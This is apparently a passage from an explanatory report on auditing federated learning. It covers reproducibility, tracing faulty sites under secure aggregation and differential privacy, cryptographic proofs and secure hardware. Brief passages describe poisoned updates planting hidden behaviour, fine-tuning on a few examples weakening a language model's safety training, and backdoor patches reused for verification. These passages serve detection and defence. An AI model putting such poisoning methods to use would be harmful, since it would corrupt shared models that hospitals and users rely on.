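If the records have to stay where they are, an auditor can send the analysis to each site, but someone there has to get it running. Between 2022 and 2025, nine institutions in Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia built a network to train language models on patients' notes to detect medical implants and drug side effects. Peltonen and Chomutare (2026), in *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth*, write that "every debugging session needs local expertise" and every model update needs a security review. Firewall settings alone took weeks, and the partners also had to agree on what they meant by basic terms such as "data quality".

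All five countries apply the GDPR, so its limits on sending data outside Europe did not cause these problems. National authorities did interpret the law differently, but much of the work came from having nine separate institutions, each with its own computers and security staff. Peltonen and Chomutare don't say how much time or money this took, and they still favour federated training. Their account is most useful as a warning about reruns. If Hospital C reported that the lung model was 70% accurate and a rerun produced 66%, someone there would have to find out whether the software, the files or the labels had changed.

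Two other networks have made it easier to run one analysis in many places. The Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics community (OHDSI) and the European Health Data & Evidence Network (EHDEN) both use a common format, OMOP. Before any study begins, each site converts its records to the same structure, medical codes and units. If one hospital records temperature in Fahrenheit and another in Celsius, a single program can read both after conversion. EHDEN has converted more than 210 data sources in 30 countries. Peltonen and Chomutare attribute the networks' success partly to years of training, workshops and shared teaching materials.

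A common format does not ensure that hospitals record the same things, however. Sheikhalishahi, Kaspar and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, converted five intensive-care databases to OMOP and applied the same analysis to each. They wanted to predict whether doctors could reduce a patient's ventilator pressure without having to raise it again. Each case was a 24-hour record of 39 measurements, such as heart rate and oxygen levels, and the researchers excluded any case with less than 30% of the expected values. They then compared a model trained on the pooled data with a federated one. The scores are AUROCs:

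| Database | Cases excluded | Pooled model | Federated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208 US hospitals | 27% | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Boston | 10% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Augsburg | 11% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Bern | 87% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Amsterdam | 7% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Average of the five | | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The same rule removed 7% of the cases in Amsterdam and 87% in Bern. Bern's automatic monitors took readings every few minutes and generated almost a million possible cases, most of which had too few of the 39 measurements. If a hospital changed its monitoring equipment, the same code could select a very different group of cases from similar patients.

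The study also shows how a small difference in scoring can make a correct result look wrong. Sheikhalishahi and colleagues report an overall score of 0.81 for the pooled model, calculated from all the test cases together, and 0.74 for the federated one, calculated by averaging the five sites. The pooled model scores 0.77 when it is also averaged by site, so more than half of the apparent gap comes from the scoring method. An auditor who had the right model and data but averaged by site would get 0.77 instead of 0.81, and might accuse the researchers of exaggerating.

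The researchers had copies of all five databases and simulated the federation on one computer. Their results are good evidence about the limits of a common format, but the researchers did not face the firewalls and absent colleagues that slowed the Nordic-Baltic network.

### Why a federated training run is hard to repeat

Retraining a federated model is harder than rerunning a test, because each round starts from the result of the one before. A small difference in an early round can therefore affect every later one.

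Sites may fail to reply in time. In the system described by Baracaldo, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Accountable and Reproducible Federated Learning*, the aggregator waits for a set period and then continues if enough sites have answered. Which sites take part in a round can depend on something as trivial as a slow connection. In the earlier example, one parameter of the lung model started a round at 0.60, and the three hospitals' results brought it to 0.74. If Hospital C had missed the deadline, the calculation would have been:

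**(6,000 × 0.50 + 3,000 × 0.80) / 9,000 = 0.60**

The parameter would not have changed, and the next round would have started from a different model. In a federation of phones, nobody could reassemble the same participants.

The data may also have changed since the original training. Hospital C might have corrected some diagnoses or deleted the scans of patients who withdrew their consent. Some evidence disappears because nobody arranged to keep it, as happened with FAMOS's monitoring data. A hospital is right to correct its labels, but unless it keeps a copy of the old ones, nobody can retrain the model exactly as it was.

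Differential privacy also makes results harder to reproduce because it relies on random noise. Suppose the aggregator adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the parameter after each round. Even if everything else were identical, the results of two honest runs of a single round would typically differ by about 0.07. The aggregator could reproduce the noise if it saved the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the noise. But anyone who obtained the seed could subtract the noise and remove the privacy protection.

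An auditor could instead retrain the model several times and check whether the original's results fall within the normal range. If ten new models found between 90% and 93% of tumours and the original found 98%, the company would need to explain the difference. However, every extra run on the same patients' data reveals a little more about them. Some systems also rule out reruns, and Google has deliberately blocked them for earlier rounds in one of its designs.

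### Records that would make a rerun possible

Baracaldo and colleagues propose a log that would let an auditor check each stage of federated training. The participants sign their entries with private cryptographic keys, so they cannot later deny having made them, and store them in a shared ledger that reveals any attempt to alter it. For the lung model, the log would contain these records:

| Record | Who signs it | What the auditor can check |
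|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, settings and number of rounds | Project owner, aggregator and hospitals | Everyone followed the same plan |
| Digital fingerprint of the data, their source and how staff prepared them | Each hospital | The data have not changed since training |
| Model sent out in each round | Aggregator and hospitals | The hospitals received what the aggregator sent |
| Local settings and resulting update | Each hospital | Repeating the local training gives the same update |
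| Which hospitals replied, and their updates | Aggregator | The aggregator combined the updates correctly |
| Changes made after training | Aggregator | The log accounts for the final model |

The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from the data. Changing even one label changes the code. The hash can therefore show that Hospital C's scans are no longer the ones the hospital used in training, but it cannot show what changed or recover a deleted scan.

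With a complete log, an auditor could repeat the aggregator's work without any patient data. For the parameter above, the auditor would take the three logged values, apply the weights and check that the answer was 0.74. If it was, the auditor could pick a few rounds at random and ask each hospital to repeat its local training from the logged model. This would take much less work than repeating the whole run, and if a hospital had been offline in one round, the auditor could still check the others. To get exactly the same update, the hospital would also need the same software and the same random order of scans, so it should save the seed for that order too.

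Baracaldo and colleagues built a prototype for German cities that wanted to sort citizens' suggestions by topic without sharing the texts. The log recorded five participants, ten rounds and a waiting time of up to 600 seconds. One city's entry included a hash and the size of its training set, 703 texts. The signature on this entry would prove that the city made it, but not that the texts were genuine or correctly labelled.

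Privacy is probably a bigger obstacle to keeping the hospitals' updates than storage is. If the lung model takes up 100 megabytes and the three hospitals train it for 200 rounds, their updates would fill about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Giving the aggregator a log of individual updates, though, would defeat the purpose of secure aggregation. Each hospital could store its own updates instead, but an auditor who arrived two years later would need all three to have kept them.

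## Tracing a failure when individual contributions are hidden

When a company trains a model on pooled records, an auditor who can open those records can trace a fault fairly directly. Suppose the regulator investigating the lung model notices that most of the missed tumours are in scans from old machines. It asks radiologists to re-read the training scans from old machines. If they find tumours labelled as healthy tissue, those labels may have caused the failure, but a model can do badly on old scans for other reasons. So the regulator corrects the labels, retrains the model and tests it again. If the new model finds the tumours, the wrong labels caused the failure.

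Developers inspect records in this way all the time. Augenstein, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Models for Effective ML on Private, Decentralized Datasets*, list six tasks that usually depend on it, including checking that the data look sensible, studying a model's mistakes and finding out why some groups of users get poor results. Federated training rules out direct inspection, but some of the auditor's steps survive:

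| Step | Pooled records | Federated training | Federated training with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study the model's mistakes on test scans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Re-read suspect training scans | Yes | Only at each hospital | Only at each hospital |
| Compare what each hospital contributed | Yes, from the scans | Yes, if someone kept the updates | No |
| Leave out a hospital and retrain | Yes | If the other hospitals take part again | If the other hospitals take part again |

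The regulator can still have the model retrained without one hospital at a time, because nobody has to see a hospital's update to leave that hospital out. This would take three new models with three hospitals but 50 with 50 hospitals, and each of those 50 would require the cooperation of the other 49 hospitals. The result could also mislead. Leaving out Hospital C would remove the wrong labels that caused the failure, but it would also remove the only images from old scanners, so the new model might miss even more tumours.

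A fault can also appear a long way from its cause. Oh and Bui describe how one silent failure may lead to another. A site with skewed records trains a biased adapter, which makes the model's performance uneven once it is combined with other adapters, and the model then does badly on unfamiliar data. An auditor who started from those poor results would have to work backwards through the aggregator to a single site. Oh and Bui present these links as plausible but did not measure them. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples can weaken a language model's safety training, so the cause may be a very small part of one site's data.

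### What secure aggregation hides

In secure aggregation, the sites disguise their updates in such a way that the disguises cancel out in the total. Each pair of sites agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One site adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose the mask is 5 for A and B, −4 for A and C, and 7 for B and C, and the first site in each pair does the adding:

| Site | True update | Effect of the masks | Number sent |
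|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +5 − 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | −5 + 7 | 5 |
| C | −11 | +4 − 7 | −14 |
| Total | −6 | 0 | −6 |

The aggregator gets the correct total, which is all it needs to update the model, but it cannot tell that C is the outlier, even if the −14 looks suspicious. It would have received the same three numbers if A's update had been −11, C's had been 2, and the mask they shared had been 9 instead of −4. Real systems mask every parameter and draw the masks from such a large range that the numbers sent look random.

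The sites know slightly more than the aggregator. A can subtract its own update from the total to find that B and C sent −8 between them, but not which of them was responsible. In this simple version, A and B could give an auditor the masks they share with C, and the auditor could then calculate C's update as −14 − 4 + 7 = −11. Fuller versions give each site an extra mask of its own, partly to prevent this.

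Records of which sites took part in each round might help an auditor. If the total is usually about 5 when site C is offline and about −6 when it takes part, C deserves a closer look. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) makes such comparisons systematic. It borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory saves effort by testing pooled samples from several patients. The aggregator receives separate totals for overlapping groups of sites and tests each total for signs of a fault.

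With the updates above, the total for A and B would be 5 and the total for B and C would be −8. If the test flags only the −8, B is probably not at fault, because it also belongs to the group that passed, so C becomes the suspect. Grouping updates this way weakens privacy, because each update is combined with fewer others. An aggregator that also learned the total for all three sites, −6, could subtract 5 from it and recover C's exact update.

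Xhemrishi and colleagues tried the method on several image datasets. In one test with 15 sites, some of which had deliberately mislabelled their data, it missed few of them and wrongly flagged few others. The method fails when every group contains a faulty site, because it then flags every site. If all the sites are in one group, as in ordinary secure aggregation, it cannot identify which are faulty.

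### What differential privacy adds to the difficulty

Differential privacy works against tracing almost by definition, because the influence it limits is the influence an auditor wants to measure.

The usual method first shrinks any large update to a fixed limit and then adds random noise. Suppose the limit is 4. C's update of −11 becomes −4, and the total becomes 1. Shrinking the update reduces the harm C can do, but also the evidence of it. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the published total will usually be between −9 and 11. If C had sent an ordinary 2, the total before noise would have been 7, which is well inside that range, so nobody could tell from this one round whether C had misbehaved.

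How badly the noise affects an audit depends on whose influence it hides and when it is added. Noise that hides the influence of any single patient may still leave an error in 300 of Hospital C's scans visible, but noise that hides the influence of a whole hospital will tend to hide the error too. An aggregator that adds noise after combining the updates has received the exact updates and could have kept them for an auditor. If each hospital adds noise before sending its update, no exact copy exists outside the hospital.

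### Why a mistake can look like sabotage

An auditor who could see every update still might not be able to tell whether a failure came from a mistake or an attack. *FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) changed labels in one site's training data, for example from "bird" to "cat", to imitate ordinary labelling mistakes. Xhemrishi and colleagues also changed labels, but to imitate attackers. If one radiologist misread 300 tumours and another mislabelled the same 300 on purpose, training on either set of labels would produce the same update.

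There may also be nothing wrong with the unusual site. Chowdhury, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *RollupFL* that honest updates can differ widely when sites hold different kinds of data. Hospital C's updates would probably look odd even with perfect labels, because it has the old scanners. An aggregator that automatically rejected odd updates would throw away the data the model most needed.

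An auditor can distinguish between some of these explanations by asking the hospital to repeat its local training. If the rerun gives a different update, someone may have altered the original, or the software or data may have changed. If it gives the same update, the cause is in the data or the training settings. To learn whether bad labels were deliberate, the auditor would have to find out who entered them and why.

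Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether better records would help to identify attackers. They trained a handwritten-digit recognition model for 20 rounds, with up to 30% of the sites sending harmful updates. Some attackers reversed the direction of their updates, and others exaggerated their updates to plant a hidden behaviour. At 30%, the attribution score was 0.65 with an ordinary server log and 0.95 with signed entries on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. A signature is good evidence of who sent an update. But a reversed update looks very different from one caused by an honest labelling error, so the experiment did not test the harder cases. The log also stores every site's update, which full secure aggregation would prevent.

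### Finding the responsible site

FedDebug, Gill and colleagues' tool, saves each site's model in every round, so a developer can go back through the training without interrupting it. To find a faulty site, it feeds random images to all the models and records which neurons, the small computing units in each network, become active. It then leaves out one site at a time and checks how many active neurons the remaining models have in common. If the overlap is greatest without Hospital C, Hospital C is the suspect. The tool needs no patient data or correct labels. Once it has a suspect, it can remove that site from the earlier rounds and retrain from there.

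Gill and colleagues tested FedDebug on two image datasets with 10 to 50 sites. When one site's labels were all wrong, FedDebug identified that site every time. With two to seven faulty sites, its average accuracy was 90.3%, but it fell to between 50% and 80% for one type of network with 50 sites. Accuracy also dropped when the fault was milder. When 40% of the faulty site's labels were wrong, FedDebug identified the site 58% of the time with one network and 87.5% with another. A hospital is much more likely to mislabel some of its scans than all of them, so the results for the milder fault are a better guide to the lung case.

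FedDebug assumes that honest sites resemble each other. In these tests they did, because the sites differed in how much data they held but each had a random mix of categories. The same three researchers later gave the sites more uneven mixes, using up to ten participating sites with one faulty one, and compared FedDebug with a new tool. Gill, Anwar and Gulzar (2023), in *TraceFL*, report these results for images:

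| Dataset | FedDebug, very uneven mix | FedDebug, less uneven mix | TraceFL, either mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal CT scans | 0% | 44.4% | 100% |
| Colon tissue | 0% | 68.7% | 100% |
| Everyday objects | 20% | 22% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | 14% | 36% | 100% |

On both medical datasets, FedDebug identified the faulty site 0% of the time when the mix of data across sites was most uneven. Random guessing among the ten sites would be right 10% of the time. An auditor who relied on FedDebug in these cases would have blamed the wrong hospital every time.

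TraceFL does better because it starts from a particular answer and asks which site contributed most to it. For each neuron in the shared model, it calculates:

**Site's contribution = gradient × (n_k / n) × Σ (site's weight × input)**

The gradient measures how much the model's answer would change if the neuron's output changed slightly. The fraction n_k / n is the site's share of the training examples, as in federated averaging, and Σ sums over the neuron's inputs. Suppose a neuron has one input and that both the input and the gradient equal 1. If the three hospitals' weights are 0.50, 0.80 and 2.00, as in the earlier averaging example, their contributions are 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20. Hospital C supplies 27% of the neuron's output, although it has only 10% of the scans. TraceFL adds up these contributions across the network, counting later layers more heavily, and ranks the sites.

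Across six image and text datasets, TraceFL identified the site with the planted fault 99.3% of the time. In one example, the researchers relabelled cancer-associated tissue as fat at a single hospital. TraceFL also scored about 99% on correct predictions, but that score is easier to achieve because the researchers counted TraceFL as right if the site it named held training examples of the predicted category. When the lung model misses a tumour, it predicts "no tumour", and all three hospitals have plenty of healthy scans, so by that standard TraceFL would be right whichever hospital it named.

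A high contribution does not prove fault either. Hospital A has 60% of the weight in every round, so it could easily top the ranking without being at fault. TraceFL also divides responsibility only among the sites in the round it examines. That would not matter for three hospitals that take part in every round, but in a federation of phones, the phone that caused the failure might have left long before.

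TraceFL worked under differential privacy in the one setting where its developers tested the combination, a text classifier. It identified the right site every time at three noise levels, although the strongest noise cut the classifier's accuracy to 89%, from about 97% with less noise. But the aggregator could still see each site's model. TraceFL and FedDebug both require that access, so neither would work under full secure aggregation.

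TraceFL handles only classification, in which a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models that write text. It attributes each token to the sites that contributed to it and reports an average accuracy of 98.62%.

### Recognising a fault without seeing the data

An auditor may be able to fix a fault without knowing which site caused it. Augenstein and colleagues at Google trained an extra model across the federation, with differential privacy, to generate artificial examples resembling the hidden data. A developer could then look at these instead of the real examples.

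Their first experiment imitated a phone keyboard, using posts by 342,477 users of the programming question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The researchers planted a bug that joined the first two words in 10% of sentences. Without the bug, the unknown words that the model generated most often were programming terms such as "regex", but with it, "i have" and "i am" topped the list. Real words do not contain spaces, so a developer would quickly suspect the code that splits sentences into words.

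The other experiment imitated a banking app that reads handwriting on cheques. A bug swapped light and dark on half of the phones. Augenstein and colleagues trained one image generator on users for whom the app worked well and another on users for whom it worked badly. Comparing the characters produced by the two generators made the inversion obvious.

These were demonstrations without an accuracy score, and the researchers knew which bugs they had planted. The method should work with secure aggregation because it needs only the sum of the users' updates. However, it shows what kind of fault occurred, not which phone or hospital it came from.

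It also needs many participants. Differential privacy measures the possible leak with a number called epsilon, and smaller values mean stronger protection. The keyboard experiment had an epsilon of 9.22. The handwriting experiment, with only 3,400 users, had an epsilon of about ten million, which is practically no protection. Augenstein and colleagues calculated that an app with two million users could reduce epsilon to between 1.48 and 2.38. *GS-WGAN* (2020) describes a later method that produced better images from the same handwriting dataset and reduced epsilon by a factor of about 10,000. Starting from ten million, that would still leave it at around 1,000.

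For the lung model, the artificial scans would also have to be extremely realistic. A radiologist could spot an inverted image at once, but might need fine detail to see that a small tumour was mislabelled. Augenstein and colleagues acknowledge that finding some bugs requires much better generated examples than theirs, and that a bug affecting only a little of the data remains hard to find.

### Naming a party through encrypted audits

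*Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different weakness in tracing, which is that a hospital expecting an audit could quietly correct its labels and submit the new version as its original training data. The paper's system, Arc, is built for secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly process data that none of them can see. Arc issues a cryptographic receipt that ties a prediction to the model that made it and to that model's training data. If a clinic later complains about the prediction, the parties can run an audit on the same hidden data, and Arc will detect any substitution. It can also identify a party that tries to sabotage the audit by dropping out.

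Arc can trace a failure while the data stay hidden. For example, an audit could estimate how the prediction would change without each hospital's data in turn, then identify the hospital with the largest effect. A federation using ordinary secure aggregation would probably have to change how it trains, or at least how it records its inputs, before it could use Arc.

Lycklama and colleagues report that their method of checking inputs is up to 10,000 times faster and up to a million times more compact than the alternatives they compared, so the audits may be practical to run. How often an audit names the right hospital depends on the calculation the auditor chooses. *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning* has the same goal of tracing an integrity problem to the responsible party. In both cases, the cryptography protects the record of what each party supplied. Like the signatures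 in Baracaldo and colleagues' log, it cannot show that the labels were correct.

### Keeping the contributions separate

Another option is to keep each contribution separate. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, in which each data owner's influence stays in its own module. All the owners start from the same public model. Each one trains an extra module, called an expert, on its own data and leaves the public part unchanged. The finished model contains all the experts and a router that chooses which of them to use for each piece of text. The owners never exchange updates in rounds, so FlexOlmo is more an alternative to ordinary federated training than a version of it.

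An auditor could take a question that the model answers badly, switch off one expert at a time and see which removal improves the answer. This would take much less computation than retraining the model without each owner's data in turn. Removing an expert also removes the influence of the data it was trained on, which is difficult in a blended model.

Shi and colleagues tested a version with one public expert and seven others, trained on datasets that stood in for private collections, such as news, computer code and mathematics. The average score on 31 tasks rose from 42.4 for the public model to 52.4 for the combined one. When they removed the news expert, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks. This is encouraging for tracing, but they did not plant a fault and ask someone to find it, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with TraceFL's. Even if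 removing an expert improved an answer, that would not prove the expert had caused the fault, because the router would also have started using the remaining experts differently.

Unlike secure aggregation, separate modules require each owner to hand over the full weights of its expert, and those weights can reveal some of the data. Shi and colleagues tested this with 10,000 mathematical documents from the combined model's training set, giving each model the opening words and trying to make it reproduce the rest. The combined model reproduced 0.7% of the documents, a model trained on the mathematics alone reproduced 1.6%, and a public model that had never seen them reproduced 0.1%. A hospital could hardly accept 70 leaked records in 10,000. Shi and colleagues recommend that owners of sensitive data train their experts with differential privacy. An auditor could still remove Hospital C's module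 to find out whether it was at fault, though the noise that differential privacy adds might make the module less useful.

### An aggregator at the border

*Federated Forensics* (Withanage, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) considers federated training among police agencies in different jurisdictions. Two of its seven requirements conflict. The agencies must protect case information, but they must also keep records that let an outsider establish, perhaps years later, who contributed what to the model. Secure aggregation and differential privacy help protect the case information but weaken those records.

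The lung case suggests that this conflict could surface in healthcare, although Withanage and colleagues think it stays dormant there because no outsider has an interest in disputing where one hospital's contribution came from. A regulator investigating missed tumours would have that interest, and so would a patient suing for damages.

One proposed partial solution is to choose the protection separately at each level of aggregation. A regional police authority may be legally entitled to see the individual updates from agencies in its own region, so it may not need secure aggregation. Stronger protection could begin where the combined update leaves the region. Flower, a widely used framework for federated training, does not support this because it applies the same privacy settings at every level.

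The researchers also built a prototype that places an aggregator at the jurisdiction's border. It uses restricted updates for the regional model but blocks them from the national one. They simulated four agencies in two regions, which trained a model to recognise eight families of malicious software. Two of the families were restricted, and only the agencies in one region held examples of them. That region's agencies achieved the following accuracy on the restricted families:

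| Arrangement | Accuracy | Does the restricted knowledge leave the region? |
|---|---|---|
| One federation that ignores the restriction | 97.4% | Yes |
| One federation that leaves out the restricted data | 0% | No |
| An aggregator at the border | 93.0% | No |

The 0% result was inevitable because a model cannot recognise a category that was never in its training data. The more useful finding is that performance was only 4.4 percentage points lower when the rule was obeyed at the border than when it was ignored. The aggregator blocked all 50 restricted updates and passed the 100 others. However, the system ran on one computer without encryption, and every agency labelled its data honestly. The aggregator would have passed a restricted update that an agency had marked as unrestricted.

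The aggregator's log, which records each update and whether the aggregator let it cross the border, may be more useful to an auditor than the extra accuracy. But the log of exclusions stays in the region, because telling the national level that something was missing could reveal a secret investigation. A home regulator with access to the log could see which agencies' updates shaped the regional model, but a foreign regulator testing the national model might not know that the region had withheld anything.

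Withanage and colleagues specify where the system must write its audit records, but not what the records should contain, how an outsider would verify them, or how to preserve attribution when the updates also need privacy protection. They note that Flower already works with FedDebug and TraceFL, but both tools were made for developers, and it is still unclear how to turn their output into an explanation that a court would accept.

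## Whether proofs and secure hardware can replace inspection

If the lung model's regulator has only signed logs, it must ask Hospital C to repeat the training to confirm that the hospital computed an update from its own scans. Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware can produce evidence of this during training, which an auditor in another country could then check without opening any patient's record.

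### What an auditor could verify without seeing data

Rizzini and colleagues compared 13 systems of this kind, published between 2021 and 2025, by what they let someone verify:

| Subject | What the regulator could verify about the lung model | Systems that cover it fully | Systems that cover it partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Each hospital used the scans it had committed to | 3 | 0 |
| Training | Each hospital followed the agreed training procedure | 4 | 5 |
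| Aggregation | The aggregator combined the right updates in the right way | 8 | 2 |

They conclude that proof of aggregation is fairly mature, while proof of training takes a lot of computation and rarely works for modern models. The count of four is generous, because two of those systems handle only very small models. Several systems with partial coverage check a substitute for training, such as whether the resulting model reaches a certain accuracy.

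Few systems prove anything about the data, although doing so takes little computation. A hospital only has to calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of its dataset once and refer to it in each training round. In one system, the proof took 26 milliseconds for a small image-recognition network.

The regulator would want evidence about the data, the training and the aggregation, because even if Hospital C proved that it had trained correctly on the right scans, the aggregator could still leave the hospital's update out of the shared model. Only one of the 13 systems, ExclaveFL, fully covers all three, and its full design needs changes to the processor's built-in software that no manufacturer has made.

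### How a zero-knowledge proof works

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs. In the earlier averaging example, the aggregator combined three hospitals' values for one parameter and got 0.74. To prove this, it needs each hospital to publish a commitment, a short code that conceals the hospital's value but stops anyone from changing it later. The aggregator then proves that the hidden values a, b and c satisfy this equation:

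**6,000a + 3,000b + 1,000c = 10,000 × 0.74**

The true values are 0.50, 0.80 and 2.00, which make both sides 7,400. If the aggregator had reported 0.80 instead of 0.74, the right side would be 8,000. The aggregator could not choose other values to make up the difference, because the commitments fix them.

A real model requires millions of such equations, and checking them one by one would take the auditor as long as redoing the work. Many proof systems therefore combine the equations into polynomials and check those at random points. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than a million points. If the auditor picks a point at random from 2^64 possible values, a false claim has about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of passing. The prover also adds random numbers to mask the values that the check would otherwise reveal.

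A foreign regulator can check such a proof as easily as the home regulator can, even years later, as long as someone has kept the proof and the commitments. With several older methods, only participants who had received secret parameters could check the results, so Rizzini and colleagues left those methods out of their comparison.

### What the proofs cost

The survey gives these costs for one round of training:

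| What the proof shows | Model | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A site's update stays within agreed limits | ResNet-20 (images) | 76 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| A site's model reaches an agreed accuracy | Small network for handwritten digits | 82 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| The aggregator combined 32 sites' updates correctly | ResNet-18 (images) | 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| The aggregator combined 32 sites' updates correctly | ResNet-50 (images) | 55 minutes | 27 minutes |

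The researchers used different computers, so the rows are only roughly comparable. At 55 minutes a round, proving 200 rounds of aggregation would take just over a week. This is slow for simple averaging, but a group of hospitals could probably accept the delay.

Hospitals that only want to know whether the aggregator included their updates can use a faster method. In *Repurposing Backdoors for Good*, Qin, Yang and Tang (2026) have one secretly chosen site in each round train its update to misclassify images that contain a tiny patch. If the shared model makes the same mistake, the aggregator included that update. Later training erases the effect. For ResNet-18, this check was more than 1,000 times faster than the cryptographic methods they compared it with. However, an outside auditor would have to trust the hospital's report of the result, because only the hospital knows its patch.

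Proving that a site trained correctly is much harder, because the proof has to cover every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image-recognition network. That time is for a simplified version of the network and only 16 images per step, according to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In the lung example, Hospital A takes 600 steps a round for 200 rounds, so at that rate its proofs would take about three years and five months.

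A faster system exists for some networks. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes zkDL, which uses graphics processors to prove a step in under a second for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, Hospital A would need less than a day and a half. But Rizzini and colleagues point out that proof systems still don't handle some operations in modern networks well, so zkDL might not work for the lung model.

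*Optimistic Verifiable Training* proposes having a trusted auditor replay the training instead, and reports that this is about 220 times more efficient than the VGG-11 proof. The replay requires the original data, so under an export ban only the home regulator could arrange it.

### Proving a test result instead

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove how a model was trained by having the developer prove how the finished model performs on a test. The auditor first chooses what to measure and what result is acceptable. The developer commits to the model's weights, and only then does the auditor reveal the test questions. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produced the reported score. The score could be an error rate, a gap between two groups or a sign that the model had memorised a particular record.

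A proof would prevent the cheating that Godinot and colleagues worried about. The company can see which questions belong to the audit, but it cannot alter the answers without invalidating the proof. The auditor never sees the weights or the training data.

For language models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, proofs took 41 to 59 seconds on texts of 512 tokens. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they took 131 seconds. Checking a proof always took less than half a second. These times cover the model's main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer. The proofs apply to a copy of the model with its weights rounded to whole numbers, and this copy may occasionally give different answers from the original.

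The company could also commit to one model and sell another. Other systems can prove that a committed model produced a particular answer, so a regulator could ask for such proofs for a sample of the answers clinics receive.

The developer still has to see the test questions, so a localisation law could stop the regulator from using patients' scans as test cases.

### How secure hardware provides evidence

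A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. It is meant to stop everything else on the computer, including software run by the computer's owner, from reading or changing what happens inside.

Attestation lets an outside auditor confirm which program is running on secure hardware. When the program loads, the hardware calculates a hash of the program's code. It signs the hash, together with a random number from the auditor, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the expected program. The random number prevents the computer's owner from reusing an old signature.

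Ordinary attestation covers only the program as it was at startup, so a hospital could run the approved program on the wrong scans and the attestation report would look the same. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) solves this by making the hardware sign a record of each training step, with hashes of the input data, code and output.

An auditor can link these records into a chain. If Hospital C's result is missing from the aggregator's inputs, the aggregator left it out or someone altered it on the way. If the hash of Hospital C's dataset changes between rounds, the hospital changed its data. The auditor can also confirm, without seeing a hospital's records, that the hospital ran an agreed program to remove personal details from them.

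This slows training far less than a cryptographic proof does. The latest version, from November 2026, slowed training by less than 12%. The first version, which Guo, Vaswani and colleagues described in *ExclaveFL* (2024), slowed the language models GPT-2 and BERT by 9% each. It slowed LeNet, a tiny image network, by 29%, because LeNet trains so quickly that the fixed time needed to create the records is a larger share of the total. GPT-2 has 137 million parameters, almost 14 times as many as the simplified VGG-11.

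Secure hardware requires the auditor to trust its manufacturer. Rizzini and colleagues write that attestation depends on services and certificates that manufacturers control and change over time, which could complicate an audit several years later. The processors in these systems come mainly from AMD and Intel, so a Chinese regulator would rely on an American company's signature. Someone also has to read the approved program, because a matching hash does not show that the program does what its developer claims.

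### Google's system for its phone keyboard

Google already uses secure hardware to train models for Gboard. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe how it works:

1. The phone downloads an encryption key. It checks a public log for the software that manages the keys and for a policy that lists the programs allowed to process the data.
2. The phone encrypts its training data and uploads them with the policy attached.
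3. The key service, which also runs on secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to programs on the list.
4. A listed program trains the model inside secure hardware and adds noise for differential privacy. Google sees only the results that the program releases.

In Google's older system, phones trained the model and uploaded updates. Over 38 days of training a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new system collected data from 17.8 million phones in about six days and used data from all of them. For an English model, the new system cut training from two months to three weeks and reduced the measured privacy loss to a third, with no significant change in how fast people typed or how often they corrected the model's suggestions. The largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters.

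In the older system, phone owners could inspect the software on their phones with considerable effort, but they could not verify what Google's servers did. Now anyone can read the training program in the log, rebuild the accompanying software from its published source code and confirm that the hashes match. An expert can work out from the program whether the promised privacy protection holds.

But Google can keep some of the processing secret by loading a hidden procedure while the program is running, as long as the program applies it to each user's data separately. An auditor can confirm that the procedure does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but cannot see what it does. If it discarded messages in a particular dialect, the keyboard might serve speakers of that dialect badly, and an auditor could not learn why from the log.

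The log also contains no evidence about whether the finished model behaves well. Even if Google ran exactly the program it published, the resulting keyboard could suggest insults, and an auditor would have to test the keyboard to find out.

### Why Google blocks reruns of earlier rounds

Repeating a training run is difficult in any federation, but Google's system is designed to prevent it. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes during round 206. It may restart from the saved state of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, because it would then produce a second version of a model it had already released.

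Each rerun would add different random noise, and anyone with several of the results could reduce the noise by averaging them. If the true value is 7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, one result reveals little, but the average of 100 results would have an error of only about 0.5. An auditor who asked for 100 reruns would therefore destroy most of the privacy protection that the published program is meant to provide.

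The decryption keys also expire, after 30 days in one example. After that, even a program on the list could not examine the original data for an auditor. The best time to prepare for an audit is therefore before the phones upload anything. The system can run evaluations as well as training, so a regulator could ask Google to include an audit program in the policy from the start.

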